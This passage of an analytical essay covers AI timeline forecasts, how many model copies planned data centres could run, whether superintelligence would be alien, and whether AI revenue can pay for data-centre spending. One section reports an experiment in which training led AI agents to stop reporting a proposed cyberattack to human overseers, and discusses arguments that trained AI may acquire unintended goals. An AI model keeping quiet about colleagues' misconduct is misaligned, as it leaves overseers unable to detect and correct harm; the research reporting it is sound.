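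For the stage before the Automated Coder, the original version relied on METR's time-horizon trend. The forecasters had to guess what horizon full automation requires and whether each doubling of the horizon would come faster than the last. With project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, assuming a steady doubling time moved the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

In the next stage, automated programmers can run experiments as fast as the lab's compute allows, so further progress depends mostly on research taste, the ability to choose better experiments. Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Under the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, if taste was the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last in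 the middle case. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, which can make gradual progress explosive within months.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

*AI 2027* was never quite its authors' central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time it appeared, and that other members of the team expected later dates. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year. The medians since then are for several different milestones:

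| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | 2030 (Automated Coder) | mid-2032 (Automated Coder) |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | mid-2030 (Automated Coder) |
| August 2026 | about the end of 2028 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | about 2030 (Superhuman AI Researcher) |
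| November 2026 | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) |

Forecast dates moved later in December 2025, more because of new equations than new evidence. With Lifland's settings, full automation of programming came about five years later than in the fast version of the older model. About two of those years came from giving early AI assistance less effect on research. The older model accidentally left out any increase in the difficulty of improving algorithms, and it contained an error that exaggerated AI's help. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and counting the compute needed for experiments added another. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported the new date for superintelligence as 2034.

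Evidence did change the April forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's faster trend and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what the measurements meant. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

By August the forecasters preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If uplift were only 1.2, the date would be about a year later.

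On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after 11 weeks of work with the company's data and staff. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

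In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

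They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, while extending staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. It deserves the least weight because the model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance, so the matching simulations probably have unusual settings, and the forecast depends heavily on them. The forecasters also had not worked out why the model had been wrong.

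METR's estimate also has problems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR's wider range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3, and a result at the low end would be much less surprising. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that progress has sped up but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

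Even so, the finding is a problem for forecasts based on compute alone. If capabilities can grow nearly twice as fast without faster growth in compute, slower growth in compute may not delay them proportionally.

### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its panel included experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). They estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

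This milestone is much broader than automating AI research, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. But breadth does not explain the whole gap, because Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about as broad and requires more skill. On that milestone, the two groups do disagree by decades. Assuming arrival this century also makes the panel's medians earlier, because it excludes later dates and the possibility that the milestone is never reached.

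The panel answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, the Riemann proof and METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates by one to three years, so the panel's might move too, though nobody knows how far. The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the timing. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 when asked about machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 when asked about automating every occupation.

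### How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of particular results are easier to score than forecasts of superintelligence:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Missed; Anthropic's own share was above 80% in May 2026 |
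| Trend in late 2025: a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | METR thought unreleased models had probably reached it by March 2026 |
| Terence Tao, October 2026: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2050 | November 2026 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that most of the 65% reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted, but within a year they believed that this speed-up was ahead of the scenario.

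Cotra's shorter-range forecasts also missed in both directions. Those for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue, according to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In the newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that forecasts of software ability made in January 2026 looked much too conservative within weeks.

Predictions that AI would soon take over whole jobs, such as the radiologist's, have usually been too early. The personal-assistant agents of 2025 struggled to attract users, as *AI 2027* had predicted. Revenue can therefore beat forecasts even while AI affects employment later than predicted.

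People who expect superintelligence soon have been poor at predicting how quickly new abilities take over real work, while sceptics have been poor at predicting how long tests will stay hard for AI, and even worse in mathematics. Neither camp's record justifies accepting its dates without adjustment. Short extrapolations of measured trends have done better, with errors of months, but they do not show when a trend will change. Forecasters' opinions have also changed faster than the technology. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes forecasters expecting AGI soon in early 2025, becoming sceptical later that year and expecting it soon again in 2026, while AI kept getting more useful.

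No forecaster yet has a track record on the most important step, from automated AI research to superintelligence. The next clear test is Anthropic's March 2025 forecast that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, gave this a 6% chance and proposed counting the forecast as wrong if AI clearly cannot do virtually all AI research without human help by the start of July 2027.

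## Could the planned data centres run a superintelligence, and would it be alien?

One possible route from human-level AI to superintelligence is to run more copies of the same model rather than build a smarter one. It is fairly easy to estimate how many copies the hardware could run, but much harder to say what a very large group of them could do.

### How many copies could run at once?

By Epoch AI's estimate, the Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second. If each copy of a model works at 35 tokens per second, the number of simultaneous copies is between

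500 million ÷ 35 ≈ 14 million

and

20 billion ÷ 35 ≈ 570 million

The lower figure, for prompts of 128,000 tokens, is the better guide for agents doing long research jobs. Epoch AI finds that this capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year. Meta's planned Hyperion site would have a little under half the computing capacity of all those Blackwell chips, enough to run very roughly 7 million to 260 million copies.

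To count as a superintelligence, a system must do roughly 200,000 years of expert work in about one year. A copy that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, while a person works about 2,000, so 14 million copies would put in about 60 million person-years of work each year, 300 times the requirement. The chips could supply enough hours even if a model needed 300 times as much computing power to run as Kimi K2.6.

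Hours of work are a poor measure of ability, however. A token counts the same in a brilliant argument as in a useless one, and more copies of a model that is bad at choosing questions will pursue more bad questions. The agents whose research papers Kirgis and colleagues rejected had stopped with more than half of their model credit unspent, so they were not short of tokens.

### What digital minds gain from more compute

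Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power:

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Thinking speed | Faster reasoning on faster chips, or many lines of reasoning at once |
| Memory | Memorising much of the internet and keeping far more in mind than a person can |
| Exact copying | Starting, pausing and restoring copies that know everything the original knew |
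| Shared learning | Letting many copies learn directly from one another's experience |
| Independence from any one machine | Moving to newer or more efficient hardware |

The ability to copy AI systems matters a great deal for research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many experts takes decades, but a company with one AI system that is a capable researcher could run 20 copies within hours by taking chips away from other work.

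Shared learning works by combining changes to the weights. Each copy attempts different tasks, and the training algorithm calculates from its results how the weights should change. Averaging those changes and applying them to every copy lets each one learn from what all the others did. Labs already do this during training, but they freeze the weights before release, so the millions of copies in use today can exchange text but cannot learn from one another by updating their weights.

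Digital minds may have disadvantages too. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people form deep, general concepts partly because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know before passing it on. A machine that can transmit everything it knows may never need to do this, and so may not form such concepts.

### The argument from numbers

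Organisations achieve things that no individual could, and groups of AI systems should likewise achieve things that no single system could. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than today's, and find it hard to argue that together they would not be a superintelligence. Such a group might also be easier to manage than a human one, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee and the company would need fewer layers of managers.

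If each copy is as good as an expert in every field, and the copies cooperate at least as well as people do, the conclusion follows almost by definition. But AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it only has to match the median person, and a million people of average ability could not do the work of a physics department.

More attempts can make up for low ability in some cases. If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

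1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, 14 million attempts are almost certain to produce a correct answer, but somebody must be able to recognise it among the 14 million. Extra attempts don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving.

### Copies share blind spots

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

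The effect on group judgement is easy to calculate. Suppose N forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of one forecaster's error variance (the average squared error, if the errors average zero):

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

As the number of forecasters, N, grows, the fraction of the variance left after averaging their forecasts falls towards the correlation between them, ρ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models predicting real events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging even a million forecasts would remove only 23% of the variance at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 80% at 0.2.

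Copies of a single model should be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), researchers trained two versions of a small model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Better models may not reduce this overlap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

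Giving copies different information, tools or roles may make their mistakes more varied. Shared errors also matter less when answers can be checked reliably, because the group then needs only one correct answer. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A group of copies should therefore do much better at proofs and programs, which can be checked, than at questions of judgement, where the copies may all confidently make the same mistake.

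### What happens when agents work in teams?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested teams of agents running a small open model on 12 long technical tasks with automatic scoring. Members of each team could post their findings on a shared forum. Ten separate teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where the researchers tried both. The single team did worse with 100 members than with 64.

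They explain this with an approximate formula for the best score among N independent attempts:

best score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt and σ is how much scores vary. Teamwork raises μ. On one task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points and a team of ten averaged 79.0. Running several teams adds the second term, which is absent with a single big team.

That second term grows very slowly, from about 3σ for 100 attempts to only 5.7σ for 14 million. If scores follow a bell curve, as the formula assumes, nearly all of the 14 million copies would add very little by trying the same problem separately. To add more, they would have to divide the work or build on one another's results.

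That requires communication, which takes time. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a small company, in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists that all run on the same weights. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If each communication channel takes a fraction c of an agent's time, the share of a group of n agents' time that goes on coordination is

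everyone talks to everyone: c(n − 1)

communication follows a hierarchy: 2c(n − 1)/n

If c is 5%, 21 agents who all talk to one another have no time left for anything else, while a hierarchy of any size spends at most 10% of its time on coordination. The measurements fitted the hierarchy much better. This is encouraging for very large groups, although the largest company in the experiment had only nine members.

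The team of eight specialists scored 39.0% on a set of hard mathematical proofs, while the same model working alone scored 23.8%. Much of the gain came from using more tokens. Across 12 benchmarks, a single agent allowed as many tokens achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain. The team's main advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

Teams of AI agents do worse than single agents on some kinds of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using equal compute. Teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, but 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones. The models tested are now old, and the disadvantage may be smaller with newer ones.

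Amdahl's law limits teams too, because some parts of a job cannot be divided. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives a version that allows for the cost of coordinating N agents:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − F) + F/(N × E)]

F is the share of the work that agents can divide, and E is the efficiency of their coordination. If both are 0.8, eight agents finish about three times as fast as one, and adding more agents can never make them more than five times as fast. Running each copy faster would also speed up the work that can't be divided, so on problems like these a digital mind's speed may matter more than the number of copies.

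### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In the largest publicly known test of AI teamwork, about 10,000 agents solved a mathematical problem that had been open for about 90 years. In September 2026 they proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, do not always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. The speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time.

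According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each produced about 41 tokens per second, close to the 35 assumed earlier. They wrote about 48,000 tokens on average for every message sent, so they did most of the work between conversations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

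At the lower estimate of token supply, the Blackwell chips of 2025 could have run about 1,200 efforts of this size at once. OpenAI's unreleased model is probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would make the real number smaller.

It is unclear how much the size of the group contributed, because the model was new and much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller group or with agents working separately. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. People also did some of the coordinating by giving different groups different versions of the question, moving agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and using the company's coding agent to pass useful ideas between groups.

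So a large group of agents can solve a problem that a whole field could not, at least when the answer is a proof. Superintelligence would require similar results in almost every field, including those where a computer can't check the answer.

### Superior is not the same as alien

A mind is "alien" here if its reasoning, concepts or aims are so unlike people's that they cannot understand or predict it by imagining themselves in its place. This is a separate question from how capable the mind is. A million copies of a good accountant, working day and night, would outperform any accounting firm, but another accountant could follow everything they did. An octopus has a very strange mind but is no more capable than people at that work.

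In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to be alien in this sense. They argue that developers grow an AI rather than design it, because nobody chooses the internal machinery that training produces. Human minds came from a very different process, so there is little reason to expect an AI to have the same machinery. An AI can learn to predict what people write without being like them, just as an actor can play a drunk while sober.

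Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an AI's aims. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people later invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Their desires matched what evolution selected for only while they lived in the environment where those desires evolved. An AI could likewise acquire desires that fit its training but lead to unexpected behaviour afterwards.

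The usual reply is that models have to acquire human concepts to predict the enormous amount of human writing they learn from. Some researchers even worry that AI will be too much like us. Yuan Cao, for example, objects that models can only recombine existing ideas, a possible limit that Genewein and colleagues call an "abstraction barrier". They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, however much text it had. A system with this limit might still become superintelligent through speed and numbers, but it would not be very alien.

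This reply is strongest for pretraining. Labs now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not a person would have reached them in the same way. Experiments by Zarov and colleagues show on a small scale what it can do. As training went on, their companies of AI agents developed hierarchies, and the share of companies in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Both habits are familiar from human companies, but the software had given the agents human job titles and a message board from the start.

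Training also had an unintended effect in a simulated test where other agents pressed the model's agents to join a cyberattack. The model's agents refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which any of them reported the plan to human overseers fell from 77% to zero. The researchers suspect this was because training never rewarded reporting. The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers do not choose everything a model learns, but the behaviour is hardly alien, since people also keep quiet about colleagues' misconduct.

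Models' uneven abilities are better evidence that they are not yet superintelligent than that their minds are alien. The unevenness looks strange by human standards. GPT-6 Astra does better on FrontierMath than on ordinary computer tasks, though few professional mathematicians would find the computer tasks harder. Automatic scoring probably explains much of this.

People also struggle to understand some of AI's results, such as the Riemann proof. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's new rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining each paper. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

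The rules are weak evidence of alien minds, because an author who never had to think an argument through can fail to understand it even if it is ordinary. Volume is also part of the problem, since AI could simply produce too much work for people to follow. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number.

### Would more intelligence mean more power?

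Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI much power over the world. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in institutions, laws and the ways people choose to use it. An AI cannot remove those limits by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it.

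They also think there are few real-world tasks at which AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. More calculation keeps producing better chess moves, but skilled forecasters with simple tools may already be close to the best anyone can do with the available information.

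Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as it is possible to be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that it grows as those tools, including AI, improve.

They may be right about elections, which depend partly on facts that nobody has. But a system could gain power without being better than the best person at any one task. A system only as persuasive as a trained campaigner could still hold millions of conversations at once and use what it learned from each.

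The external limits on AI also vary in strength. An AI would need land, permits and workers to build a factory, but it may need little more than a flaw in a program to breach a computer's security. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could let someone with limited access to a computer take control of it. The AI also drafted repairs, so the same ability can improve security. People can remove other limits by giving agents money, accounts and authority, and competition gives them a reason to. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, so their argument is partly a recommendation and will hold only if people keep those limits in place.

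### What no superintelligence could do

The speed of light would limit any mind, because no signal can travel faster. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to go halfway around the world. In that time, a copy working at 35 tokens per second would write about two tokens, and one working a thousand times faster would write more than 2,000. The faster the copies think, the longer the wait for a message from a distant copy will seem.

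Computation also needs energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. An H100 chip uses more than 200 million times as much for each 16-bit operation. Each operation involves many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but the chip is still far from the limit.

Missing information is a more immediate obstacle. In weather and other chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow quickly. If they double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. When nobody can accurately simulate living things, economies or societies, learning about them also requires experiments, which take time. Building anything takes materials and energy.

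Mathematics sets limits too. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Playing provably perfect chess would require a search too large for any practical computer.

We can infer little from these limits about what a superintelligence could achieve. Chess programs beat every human player without playing perfectly, because good shortcuts exist. Genewein and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. For many hard problems, we may only learn how good a shortcut can be by finding it and trying it.

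## Can sales of AI services pay for the build-out?

Companies have to pay for data centres long before anyone knows whether the machines inside can produce a superintelligence. At first, most of the money came from the profits of a few large companies. Their spending has begun to exceed the cash their businesses bring in, so they are also borrowing, and the lenders expect to be repaid from sales of AI services.

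### How much are companies spending?

Published totals differ mainly because they cover different companies.

| Companies covered | 2025 | 2026 | Expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about $440 billion | about $800 billion | over $1 trillion |
| America's biggest technology companies | $450 billion | $900 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | about $470 billion | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

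The 2025 figure for the five companies follows from IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), and the later figures come from Barron's. The second row is from Mint, and the third is TrendForce's count. IEEE ComSoc attributed about three-quarters of the five companies' 2026 spending to AI.

Forecasts of this spending have been far too low. In December 2025 analysts expected the five companies to spend a little over $600 billion in 2026. By November 2026 the companies' own plans totaled about $820 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, an analysis on a German investment site. Barron's found that analysts had raised their estimates for 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade.

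### What do OpenAI and Anthropic earn?

Both labs usually quote annualised revenue, or "run rate", which is what they would earn in a year if recent sales continued. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12. This gave $81 billion at the end of October 2026, about $10 billion more than a month earlier. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, so one strong month can raise the run rate well above what the company has been collecting.

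OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the partners' cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI leaves these sales out of its revenue figure, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. Investors who tried to recalculate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method arrived at the $70 billion that newspapers reported in September.

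If the 2025 share still holds, subtracting the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's run rate by only about $6 billion. Leaving out all sales on which partners take a cut would lower it by $38 billion, to less than OpenAI's, so the choice of method can affect which lab looks bigger.

### Who pays whom?

Suppose a firm pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic books $100 of revenue and pays Amazon a $16 fee. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, about $59 of the $100 goes to compute. If Anthropic rents all of that compute from Amazon, Amazon books $75, including the fee. If Amazon then spends $40 on chips, the chipmaker books $40.

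The three companies' revenues add up to $215, although the customer paid only $100. Each company's revenue is real, but most of the total is the same money counted again as it passes from one company to the next.

Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, which spends part of that money on their clouds. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investment. Amazon's backlog of cloud orders has more than doubled to $578 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, equal to about a fifth of that backlog. The rising value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic also accounted for most of a $53.4 billion pre-tax gain included in Amazon's second-quarter profit.

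Spending by customers outside this circle is a better measure of whether the build-out pays. That spending includes more than subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. Meta and Google also use compute to choose advertisements and videos, and the return on that compute appears in their advertising sales. The labs' revenue is therefore too narrow a measure of the return on all capex.

### What does one gigawatt have to earn?

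Investors who put K dollars into a data centre and want a return of r a year for n years need an annual payment of

K × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)]

The annual capital cost of a one-gigawatt site is $10.5 billion if the site costs $40 billion, lasts five years and has to return 10% a year. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion, assuming, as Epoch AI does, that the computing equipment draws 71% of its capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site must therefore earn about $11 billion a year.

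| Useful life | $30 billion per gigawatt | $40 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.7 billion a year | $16.7 billion | $20.7 billion |
| 5 years | $8.5 billion | $11.1 billion | $13.8 billion |
| 7 years | $6.8 billion | $8.8 billion | $10.9 billion |

All three costs per gigawatt are realistic. A former Amazon executive interviewed in In Practise's *AWS, Nebius, & AI Data Center ROIC* uses $30 billion, Colossus 2 cost about $38 billion, and The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the cost can be as much as $50 billion.

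How long the chips last matters more than the required return. Cutting the required return from 10% to 5.75% would lower the $11.1 billion only to $10 billion, while chips that lasted three years instead of five would raise it by half. Even chips that still work can stop being worth their electricity and space when newer ones do the same job for less. This has not been a problem yet, because rental prices rose in early 2026, but it would become one if supply caught up with demand.

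The table gives the whole site the same lifespan as its chips. Buildings and electrical equipment last much longer, and Epoch AI's own model, which allows for this, puts the annual cost at $8.5 billion. The cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

The former Amazon executive expects renting out a gigawatt to bring in $6–7 billion a year, less than the $8.5 billion a year that a $30 billion site needs over five years. After operating costs, about half of the rent is left, or $3–3.5 billion a year. The executive still expects to recover the outlay in five to six years, but at that rate it would take at least eight and a half, unless income rises a great deal as the site fills up.

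A lab can earn more from a gigawatt of computing capacity than the company that rents it out does. If OpenAI and Anthropic each have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, as some forecasters expect, Anthropic's annual revenue run rate comes to about $14–16 billion per gigawatt and OpenAI's to $8–10 billion. Only Anthropic's is above the $11 billion threshold, and that revenue must also cover staff and partners' fees. The investor Tunguz gives a much higher figure for 2026, equivalent to $50 billion per gigawatt. That figure would roughly match Anthropic's results if it were based only on the compute that serves paying customers, which is about a quarter of the total.

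### Does it take AGI to justify the spending?

In 2025 the venture capitalist David Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. At the time, people were talking about building 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres, while ChatGPT was earning $12 billion a year and Anthropic a little over $5 billion.

Their combined run rate is now about $131 billion, nearly eight times as much. This is far more than most people expected from software that falls short of AGI, but the proposals would require much more. At $11 billion a year per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would require $1.1 trillion in annual revenue, and 250 gigawatts about $2.8 trillion. If the two labs had to earn all of the lower amount themselves, their revenue would have to grow another eightfold.

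One of Cahn's readers replied that AI could be worth trillions a year without being AGI. In a world economy of $110 trillion, a one-off productivity gain of 3% would add $3.3 trillion a year. But most of the benefit of a new technology usually goes to its users. To pay for 100 gigawatts, AI companies would have to collect a third of that gain, which is ambitious but imaginable for very successful business software. To pay for 250 gigawatts, they would need about 84%. Cahn's claim therefore looks too strong for the 100-gigawatt proposal but reasonable for the 250-gigawatt one.

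The claim is also about proposals, and companies have built much less. The roughly 45 gigawatts of AI data centres in operation would need to earn about $500 billion a year at the same rate, including whatever they add to advertising sales. Spending already planned will quickly increase the revenue needed. TrendForce's totals for 2025 to 2027 add up to about $2.9 trillion. If three-quarters of that is for AI, that investment must earn around $580 billion a year over a five-year life, before electricity costs.

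In 2025, Cahn also argued that the probability of AGI implied by the spending and the probability implied by the science were moving apart, because companies were spending more while leading researchers were pushing back their predicted dates for AGI. A year later many forecasters had brought their dates forward again, so the spending now looks less detached from expert opinion. The labs' pay offers still draw researchers out of universities and towards one approach, which Cahn worried would be a serious mistake if AGI turned out to need a scientific idea from somewhere else.

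### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is based on Google's own count and an estimate for all providers, both of which had grown at about that rate.

Epoch AI based its estimate of demand on heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day. If all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used as much, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips could supply about 6 billion per second at the prompt lengths typical of coding agents. With demand growing 2.9 times as fast as supply, it would overtake that capacity in five months to a little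 over three years.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's customers were already facing usage limits and outages in spring 2026 because the company did not have enough servers. Labs often have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Ordering too much hurts their margins, while ordering too little sends customers to a competitor.

However, token use can grow without increasing revenue. If people use ten times as many tokens and the average price falls to a tenth, revenue stays the same. Many of the tokens in Google's count go into search summaries that nobody pays for directly, and small, cheap models may account for much of the growth.

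OpenAI's results late in the year show that demand for one lab's products can stall in the middle of a boom. Its sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September. GPT-6.2 was less well received, and neither consumers nor businesses raised their spending as much as OpenAI had expected. In October the company had told investors to expect at least $70 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). That required 40% growth in three months, but revenue barely grew in two of those months.

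Two flat months at OpenAI are weak evidence about the whole market. In the first of them, Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate, and the two labs' combined run rate rose about 8%. Customers may have preferred Anthropic's products. But a lender to OpenAI has to consider OpenAI's revenue in particular, and Anthropic tells investors that its own growth will slow, possibly sharply.

### Where does the cash come from?

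Epoch AI compared the five big cloud companies' capex with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Capex was growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, so capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It expected Alphabet's capex to exceed its cash flow in early 2027, and Meta's to do so in the third quarter of 2027.

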